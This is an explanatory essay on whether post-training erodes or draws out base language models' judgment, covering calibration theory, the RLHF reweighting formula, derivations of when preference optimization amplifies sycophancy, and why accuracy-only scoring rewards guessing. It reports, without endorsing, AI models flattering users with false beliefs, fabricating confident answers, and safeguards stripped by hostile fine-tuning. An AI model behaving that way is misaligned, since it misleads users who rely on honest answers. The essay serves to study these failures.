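# Whether post-training erodes the judgment of base language models

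## Base models, post-training and the judgment in dispute

A base model is a language model trained to continue human text but not to act as an assistant. Post-training is all later training, which turns a base model into a chatbot or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Most people have only used post-trained models. Whether models lose judgment in post-training matters most to people who want help with forecasting, philosophy or strategy, where there is often no answer key and a reply's value depends on the model's judgment.

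The erosion view holds that a base model learns good judgment from human writing and that post-training damages this judgment, making the assistant overconfident, narrow and eager to agree. The elicitation view holds that the base model's judgment is latent and unreliable, and that post-training draws it out and makes it more reliable. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "judgment" to mean different things.

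### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next in web pages, books and code. The objective is to predict what the human author wrote, whether it was wise or foolish. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of pretraining data at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens.

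Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and minimize −Σ log π(next token of the answer | instruction, answer so far), where π is the probability the model assigns. The model learns to imitate a helpful assistant instead of all kinds of authors.

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons in which a person, or increasingly another AI model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a score r, such that P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The KL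 term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It minimizes −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]), which raises the probability of the preferred answer A relative to that of the rejected answer B, with both measured against the starting model. Lambert stresses that the learned reward is a proxy for what users want, and he lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate) among the results of optimizing that reward too strongly.

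Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a checker, which compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or runs tests on code. This removes one source of error, since there is no model of human taste to exploit, but the reward reflects only what the checker can verify.

Real pipelines are messier than this order suggests. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used about 10,000 SFT examples, then trained a reward model and applied RLHF. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek started R1 (2025) with more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from an earlier reinforcement-learning run. It then applied RLVR at scale, selected about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by the resulting model, for another round of SFT, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and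 preferences. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. For most deployed models, therefore, people outside the company cannot tell which stage caused a given habit.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful exception because its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage. Even so, the boundary between base and post-trained models is blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which the developers count as base training but which deliberately includes instruction data and written-out reasoning. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's aggregate mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Comparing that base model with its assistant therefore misses the effects of midtraining. Much of the SFT data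 for the reasoning version also consists of reasoning that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated, so the SFT checkpoint already imitates other reasoning models before Olmo's own RLVR begins.

### Asking a base model a question

A base model extends the text it receives and does not treat it as a request. Lambert gives the example of the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

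A chat template formats an assistant's input with fixed markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. The documentation for PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, recommends a different prompt format for base Llama 3, because a model that has never trained on the extra markers hasn't learned what they mean. Researchers therefore get a verdict from a base model by writing a document in which the verdict is the natural next word. They often read the probabilities of the candidate words instead of letting the model write.

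Prompt format can confound comparisons between base models and assistants. A base model may do badly because the document it was given was clumsy, and an assistant may do badly because plain text is not the format it was post-trained on. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, therefore compared the models both in their own formats and in the same format. They measured how well each model in 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that real people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Every prompt ended in a half-finished data record, so that the next token had to be the decision. With each model in its own format, the base models won 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models in a pair read the same plain text, and by 5.3 to 1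 when both read the chat template. Format therefore explains at most part of the gap. Two of the reworded prompts failed completely because the base models put almost no probability on any of the decision words, which shows that a base model's results can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

### Why text prediction might teach judgment at all

Both views depend on the base model containing something of value to erode or elicit. Harry Law argued that it does in *Alignment By Default?*, published by the Cosmos Institute in April 2026. Law reasons that to predict the next token in a complicated argument, a model must represent something about how arguments fit together, and to predict the next token of a moral deliberation, it must represent something about moral reasoning. People write with standards in mind. A promise binds the speaker, for example, and an excuse accepts a rule but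 claims an exception to it. A model that predicts such writing well has to track those standards, whether or not it takes a stance on them. Law calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer, and he thinks competence with language may be inseparable from competence with its norms.

The argument is plausible as an argument about norms, but good judgment requires considerably more. A model that can continue a careful essay can also continue a careless one. Law raises this difficulty himself, noting that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not a saint for that reason. He replies that a model that can simulate the whole range has still absorbed the structure that post-training later works on, and he adds that models "inherit all of us", not merely the best of us. This reply fits the elicitation view well, but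 it gives less support to the view that the base model was already a good judge.

Pretraining can also produce blandness, since a model that mimics average internet text will tend to be bland even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can then add its own blandness. Without knowing what the base model would have written, a dull assistant is therefore only weak evidence that post-training eroded the model's judgment.

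### The case for erosion

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an August 2026 essay, states the erosion view most directly. Its full title proposes that the best such model "may be an intermediate training checkpoint". The essay's claim is narrower than the general view because the suspected cause is RLVR in particular.

The essay describes three ways RLVR might do harm. It may narrow a model's range of ideas, so that asking the same question many times yields fewer distinct ones. It may also train models not to admit uncertainty. If a correct final answer earns a reward and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. Models could then make confident errors on questions that have answers, or give definite replies to questions whose honest answer is "it depends" or "the question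 is confused". Finally, the prose may become more formulaic and compressed without being more precise. The author considers this the least serious harm because a dull essay can still be well reasoned.

The evidence for these claims is uneven, as the author mostly acknowledges. The essay's evidence for narrowing comes from results in mathematics and code in which base models, given many attempts per problem, solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions. Other groups dispute this. Loss of variety also predates RLVR, as observers had described it in RLHF models by 2022, and part of any measured loss is the disappearance of bad answers. For uncertainty, the essay cites OpenAI's o3 model, which fabricated answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, against 16% for its predecessor o1. This compares two post-trained reasoning models that differ in many ways, and includes no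 base model. The author knows of no measurement for the claim about treating unsettled questions as settled.

The essay concedes that post-training gives models other abilities that research requires, such as holding a long argument together, checking its steps and synthesizing a literature. A checkpoint with a wider range of ideas but no capacity to examine them might therefore be worse overall. The essay suggests that one model could generate ideas and another could attack them.

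As far as the author knows, and the essay is explicitly unsure on this point, nobody has built an evaluation that compares checkpoints with different amounts of SFT, RLHF and RLVR on philosophical or conceptual work. Ettinger and colleagues do report scores stage by stage for Olmo 3, but for mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety. The tests that the essay proposes would fill some of the gap:

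- Forecasting questions that have since resolved, put to open model families that come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.
- Questions with something wrong in them, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not), what error makes the Riemann hypothesis false (it is an open problem), or which moral theory is correct. The measure is whether models push back less as RLVR accumulates.
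- Grading by trained philosophers of a model's best attempt out of many, with attention to whether it noticed a trap in the premise and weighed alternatives, more than to the verdict.

Developers would have to keep snapshots of their models from before and after each major kind of training. Anyone could run the forecasting test now, without developers' cooperation. The philosophical grading would be the most informative but the hardest to trust, because graders disagree. Replacing them with an AI judge would pull models toward whatever that judge already favors.

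### The case for elicitation

Law argues that post-training works because it selects from norms the model learned in pretraining. The base model already represents what a helpful answer looks like, since its training text contains many of them, but it does not give such answers by default. Post-training changes how much weight the model gives to the norms it already has. In support, Law notes that a small amount of hostile fine-tuning can strip out an assistant's safeguards, yet the model still handles normative language. He also cites 2024 work on compression theory which found that models drift back toward their pretraining behavior once later training removes or contradicts the post-training signal.

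He also describes two findings that would refute him. If base models showed no greater tendency toward human behavior under one framing of a prompt than under another, that would mean pretraining had produced no normative structure. If developers could align a system never exposed to human-generated content as easily as they align a language model, that would mean human text contributes little. These are reasonable tests of whether pretraining matters, but they don't help refute the erosion view, which also assumes that pretraining matters.

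Lambert holds a related position about capability in general, which he calls the "Elicitation Theory" of post-training. On this view, the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and getting close to that limit is hard. The theory resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which post-training mostly teaches format and style, but it gives post-training a harder task. A small result on judgment itself fits this view. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning improved a model's ability to evaluate critiques in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Most of the gain came from spotting low-quality critiques, often written by models, which is a useful skill but a lesser one than judging between two good arguments.

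Large-scale RLVR challenges the elicitation view because it might teach new abilities as well as bring out existing ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports findings on both sides. In some experiments, base models match their RLVR-trained versions once each has enough attempts per problem, which suggests that the base models already had the ability. In others, the trained models produce solutions that the base model never does. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed one small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect planted reasoning mistakes. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, scoring between 0.798 and 0.840 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLVR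 seems to have changed which reasoning the model was most likely to produce, but not how it represented mistakes internally. It is unclear how far this applies to models hundreds of times larger, or to questions without a checkable answer.

Law and the erosion essay are closer than the terms "elicitation" and "erosion" suggest, since both describe post-training as a change in which outputs are likely. Selecting from a distribution and narrowing it are the same operation. Whether the result counts as elicitation or erosion depends on which outputs the training favors and whether the model can still produce the others. Rewarding answers that users like and rewarding correct proofs could well have opposite effects on the same model.

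### Four measurable parts of judgment

"Judgment" is too broad to test, but researchers can measure how well calibrated a model's confidence is, how wide a range of considerations it brings up, how well it resists social pressure, and how sound and consistent its verdicts are.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence in its answers, whether stated in its text or implied by its token probabilities, and how often those answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The 100 answers here form one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

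The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all answers. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. Each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a mean of 0.25. A model that assigned 50% to every answer would also score 0.25, so in this example overconfidence cancels the benefit of being right 70% of the time.

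The two measures can rank the same forecasts differently. If the model had assigned 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.21, but its confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. If it had assigned 90% to the 70 right answers and 10% to the 30 wrong ones, its confidence would be far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.01, but its ECE would be worse, at 0.10. A rise in ECE after post-training, such as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, does not show whether the model has become worse at telling which of its answers are right. Some losses of calibration are also easy to correct. A forecaster who knows that a model's 90% means 70% can make the adjustment.

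Range is harder to score. The natural method is to ask a model the same open question many times and count the distinct considerations it raises. But the usual diversity measures count words and phrasings, so a low score could mean either that the model has fewer ideas or that it phrases the same ideas in fewer ways. A loss of considerations should count against post-training only if the lost ones were good.

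Independence from social pressure can be tested more cleanly. A researcher asks the model a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, or objects to a correct answer without giving a reason, and records how often the answer changes. The pressure must carry no information, because changing an answer in response to a good new argument is not sycophancy.

A verdict is sound if it matches the truth, where the truth is known, and consistent if it survives irrelevant changes of wording or order. Accuracy alone can mislead. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and each labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. A judge can produce that result because it is biased against answering "AI" or because it can't tell the difference. Laubrock separates these explanations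 using signal detection theory from psychology. The criterion is the tendency to give one answer over the other, and sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell the cases apart. A skewed criterion is easy to fix by moving a threshold, but poor sensitivity is not.

One of these parts can improve while another gets worse. A model that gives the same answer every time is consistent but has little range, and training that removes erratic answers will tend to increase consistency and reduce range. Someone who reports that post-training "improved judgment" may therefore mean one part while a critic means another.

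### Suppressed or erased, human-like or good

If an assistant does worse than its base model on one of these measures, the ability may be erased, or it may be suppressed, still in the model but no longer showing in its answers. A better prompt, repeated sampling or light retraining might recover a suppressed ability, while restoring an erased one would require an earlier checkpoint or new training. Researchers look for suppression by trying to get the old behavior back and by probing the model's internal states. Recovering the behavior is good evidence of suppression, but failing to recover it proves little, because a different prompt might have worked. Even when a probe finds the relevant information, the model may never have been able to use it in an answer.

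The results of Laubrock's main experiments match what suppression predicts. In six open model families, probes could separate human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers could not, and post-training lowered the sensitivity of those answers by 0.34 d′ on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered poorly even though probes decoded the truth almost perfectly, and post-training corrected their answers.

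Human-like judgment also differs from good judgment, and base models have a built-in advantage only in being human-like. In the multi-round games that Shapira and colleagues studied, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models did. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on choices between simple lotteries. Their predictions in the one-shot games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Law takes the result as a sign that pretraining preserves a wide range of human strategy and that post-training pulls the model toward a narrower and more normative part of it. Such narrowing is plainly a loss when the model is used to simulate a negotiation. When it is used to advise a negotiator, an accurate model of other people's grudges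 is useful, but it does not establish that the advice would be good. A critic who cites the narrowing as erosion of judgment still has to show that the people in the games were judging well.

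## What the training objectives predict

Each stage of training scores a model on something specific, so one can predict how a model would behave if training succeeded completely, before looking at real models. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities about text, whereas most later stages reward answers that score well. Much of what the erosion and elicitation views predict follows from this difference.

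### Why text prediction should give calibrated probabilities

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of writers who reach a certain point in a text continue with one word and 30% with another. A model that gives the first word probability q and the second 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7. The average loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, compared with 0.69 if the model is underconfident at q = 0.5 and 0.76 if it is overconfident at q = 0.9.

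A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true frequency, as is the case here. The Brier score is also proper, but ECE is not, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

A weaker argument applies to real models, none of which is the best possible predictor. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply those probabilities by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has magnitude δ, the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and their actual share of the training text. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model trained to a local minimum should therefore have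 no gap, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is only a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold.

Both arguments are about the probabilities of strings, but people who ask questions care about what the answer means. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right, so that among questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

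Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make base models calibrated because miscalibration raises the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if it gave less probability to every string in the leading group whenever its confidence was 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining has already made every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which is plausible. Related theorems support weaker versions of it, but nobody has proved it for language models.

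The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate its likely answers before writing the first word, because it has to start shifting probability at the first token. A model should be able to do this for a trivia question, but often not for a mathematics problem it works through in writing, since the final answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration from models that reason first or from models trained on anything other than log loss.

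Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of these predictions, on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

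To separate two stages of post-training, the researchers compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had SFT only and a version that had SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. This is consistent with the theory, since SFT uses log loss and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one family of small models.

The exception for written reasoning also held. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of their answers. To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-on modules for five Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, the spread of the model's own final answers. Where a module did this well, the underlying model was also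 well calibrated. Most of the failures came from cases with written reasoning. A reasoning assistant's poor calibration may come partly from reasoning itself, so comparing the assistant with a base model that answers directly would make post-training look responsible for all of it.

### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

The proper-scoring argument implies calibration to what people write, which can differ from what is true. If 80% of the texts that discuss a question repeat a myth, the best predictor assigns the myth a probability of 80%, even though the myth is false. On ordinary trivia, what people write is mostly true, so calibration to what people write looks like calibration to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their theory strictly covers only questions drawn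 from the training distribution. They assume that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if ordinary test questions came from that distribution.

This limit matters most for the questions on which the two views disagree. When a base model gives a moral position 60%, the training objective supports reading that number as a forecast of what the next author will write, not as a measure of how likely the position is to be correct or how strong the arguments for it are. A minority view that appears in 2% of texts gets about 2%, even if it is carefully reasoned. Post-training can improve on this. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some of the errors that base models reproduce from their training text, such as misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

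Calibration is also compatible with a great deal of fabrication. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should invent some facts even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can decline to answer. They compare generating an answer with classifying answers as valid or invalid, and derive the bound

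error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where m is the rate at which the model's own probabilities misclassify answers in an even mix of valid and random invalid ones, |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid and invalid answers, and δ is the calibration gap from above. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Then m is close to one half and |V|/|E| is tiny, so the error rate is close to 1 unless δ is large. In a related result for arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

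A model can escape this bound by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the paper, that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", meaning calibration in the sense of δ, agreement with the distribution of text. A model that abstains on unknown birthdays could still state accurate confidence in the answers it does give. Showing that an assistant no longer reproduces the frequencies of its training text therefore does not show that its judgment is worse.

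### What maximizing reward does to the probabilities

Here we write RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀ as (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), so a larger β means a weaker penalty. This reverses the earlier notation, where β multiplied the penalty.

For one prompt with a finite set of possible answers y, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

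Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a common constant, which enforces the sum, gives log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = βr(y) + c, where c is the same for every answer. Hence

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any two answers, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). DPO aims at the same optimum.

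Suppose the starting model expresses view A 60% of the time and view B 40% of the time, and the reward for A is higher by 0.5. With β = 4, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4, raising them from 1.5:1 to 11.1:1. The trained model expresses A about 92% of the time and B about 8%. The table shows how often it expresses A for other values of β and when A begins as the minority view.

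| β | A starts at 60% | A starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 52% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 | 92% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.0% |

In the usual reward model, a reward gap of 0.5 in favor of A means that raters choose A 62% of the time. Training turns this mild majority into a model that chooses A almost every time. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that as β grows, the probability of every answer with less than the highest reward goes to zero, however small the gap.

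Both sides can cite this formula. Advocates of elicitation can point out that it only reweights answers the starting model could already give. An answer with zero probability keeps zero probability, and two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. Advocates of erosion can point to the 92%.

The elicitation side's point is weaker than it sounds, because language models commonly give every string some positive probability. An answer that the starting model would produce once in a million attempts becomes as likely as all the others combined when β times its reward advantage reaches about 13.8. Calling this "drawing out" a latent answer is technically accurate but stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The erosion side's point is also limited, because the formula leaves every view with some probability at any finite β. In the example, someone sampling repeatedly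 would need about 12 answers on average to see view B at β = 4, and more than 220 at β = 10. View B therefore remains possible at the optimum, but a user who asks once is unlikely to see it.

The formula also gives a reason to expect preference optimization to disturb calibration. Preference optimization multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential factor, the same kind of adjustment that appears in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem. Pretraining stops when no easy adjustment of this kind improves predictions of text. Preference optimization then applies one chosen to raise reward. Suppose A and B are rival factual answers, and across many such questions the starting model is 60% confident in A and A is correct 60% of the time. If the reward favors A for reasons unrelated to truth and raises the model's confidence to 92%, accuracy stays at 60% and the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to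 0.34.

Rewarding correct answers has the opposite effect, because training then amplifies those answers. With β = 4 and a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that was right 40% of the time before training is right 97% of the time afterward on the questions it trained on.

### When preference optimization raises sycophancy

The same formula gives an exact condition for an increase in sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived. (Itai Shapira is a different researcher from the Shapira of the bargaining-game experiments.) They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the starting model's probability of endorsing it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the average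 over the correcting ones, both weighted by how often the starting model gives them. At the optimum, the probability of endorsing the belief changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Sycophancy on that prompt rises if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. Under the general theorem, the change in any measurable behavior equals its covariance with exp(βr) under the starting model, divided by Z.

Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, every endorsing answer receives a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and β = 5. The odds of endorsement, initially 3 to 7, then grow by a factor of exp(1), and the rate of sycophancy rises to about 54%. In the usual reward model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the endorsing answer over the correcting one only 55% of the time.

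The factor p(1 − p) makes the effect small where the starting model gives nearly the same answer every time. With the same reward gap, a model that endorses the belief in 1% of its answers ends up at 2.7%. On this account, the danger is greatest on questions where the starting model's answers are evenly split, including many on which people want judgment.

Averages of exp(βr) depend heavily on the highest-scoring answers, so whether sycophancy rises or falls can depend on β. Suppose that every correcting answer earns 0.5, while 90% of the endorsing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, perhaps because they are especially charming, earn 1.5. Correcting answers then have the higher mean reward. At β = 1, training lowers sycophancy from 30% to 26%. At β = 5, the high-scoring endorsing answers dominate the average, and training raises sycophancy from 30% to 86%. A developer who checked only mean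 rewards, or who tested only light training, would miss this increase. When β is small enough, however, comparing the mean rewards does give the right direction.

Itai Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the people who compared the answers. They show that, for weak optimization, endorsing answers get a higher mean reward than correcting ones exactly when raters favor them, as measured by the average log-odds of an endorsing answer beating a correcting one. Endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. The result assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and preferences that a single score per answer can reproduce exactly. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption but requires the raters' bias to exceed a margin that depends on how badly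 the scores fit their preferences. Earlier experiments suggest that raters have some preference for agreement, other things being equal.

The evidence on whether real reward models satisfy the condition is mixed. Itai Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each of a set of factual prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the reward favored correction on most of the others. They then sampled N answers per prompt from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one, which is another way to optimize a reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored endorsement and fell on the others. On this evidence, preference optimization reliably amplifies the reward's bias on a given prompt, but has no general tendency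 to produce flattery.

The theorem also leads to a correction. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every endorsing answer, with

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the example above, λ is 0.2, exactly the unwanted advantage. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

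The correction brings sycophancy back to the starting model's 30% but does not reduce it further. It also requires a detector for answers that endorse a belief and some way to know that the belief is false. Endorsement is often implicit in what an answer mentions, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers did not test the correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction would be hardest to apply to moral or strategic questions, where no one can supply a list of false beliefs.

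### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Models have an incentive to guess when "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, and the erosion view's complaint about uncertainty rests on this incentive. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, is graded by a language model and could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing an invented fact.

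Their argument is mainly about evaluation. Developers choose data, methods and final models by benchmark scores, so a habit that raises those scores tends to survive. In RLVR, a reward of 1 or 0 applies the same incentive directly to the model's weights. In both cases, the theory explains why fabrication persists, but post-training is not the only cause. Base models already guess, as the birthday argument shows, and accuracy scoring does little to discourage guessing in later training.

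The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score from answering is then −0.6 at 60% confidence, so the model should abstain, and 0.2 at 80% confidence, so it should answer. Training methods can also add a proper scoring rule to the reward, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes the Brier score for this.

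An incentive to guess doesn't necessarily produce poor judgment about uncertainty. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "probably 1912, but I'm not sure" the same credit as "1912". Binary scoring penalizes abstention but not stated doubt, so a model could in principle guess every time and still report its confidence honestly. But binary scoring doesn't reward that honesty either, so it wouldn't counteract another part of training that favored a confident tone.

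The incentive to guess does not determine the outcome either. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Both are post-trained, so post-training can evidently teach models to abstain when developers want it, though this lowers their scores slightly on the usual leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their 2026 paper when they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy.

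### What the theory leaves open

The theory predicts the direction of an effect more readily than its size. In the formula for the optimum, only the product of β and the reward gap matters, and reward scales are arbitrary, so a reported β means little without the accompanying distribution of rewards. The examples above use convenient numbers, and real gaps may be much smaller or larger. Measurements of the finished models would show the size of the effect on calibration, but developers rarely publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

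SFT uses log loss, so the proper-scoring argument applies, but the model learns the frequencies in the instruction data. If a developer collects answers from many people and 60% of them take view A, the best predictor expresses A 60% of the time. If a style guide requires every writer to take view A, or the data contains only one answer per question, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability. Dierking and colleagues state this second result for SFT with a single target answer. Log loss protects calibration only when the training answers vary as they should, so the good result for the SFT version of Mistral-7B may not carry over to other data sets, or to longer training on the same one.

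The starting model π₀ in the RLHF formula is usually an SFT checkpoint, not the base model. If SFT has already reduced view B from 40% to 4%, preference optimization will preserve or amplify that loss, and a penalty for moving away from π₀ will help keep B rare. The claim that RLHF only reweights what was already there is then true of the SFT model, but not necessarily of the base model.

Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. The formula assumes that each prompt can be optimized separately and that the model can produce any set of probabilities. An actual model uses one set of weights for all prompts, learns from a limited number of its own samples, and is trained against an approximate reward model. A useful answer that never appears in those samples earns no reward, so training may never find the one-in-a-million answer that would become more likely under the formula. The formula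 also omits the way training on one kind of question can change the answers to others, including philosophical questions that no rater ever saw.

The same gap limits what the theory can tell us about whether post-training suppresses the base model's judgment or erases it. At the exact optimum, nothing would be lost, because anyone who knew the reward could divide out the factor exp(βr) and recover the starting model's probabilities. Updates to shared weights don't guarantee this. They might suppress the old judgment or erase it, and the model could score well on the training objective in either case.

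## Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answers A, B, C and D. It grouped these probabilities by size, counting every option of every question, and plotted them against how often the options in each group were correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the model after RLHF.

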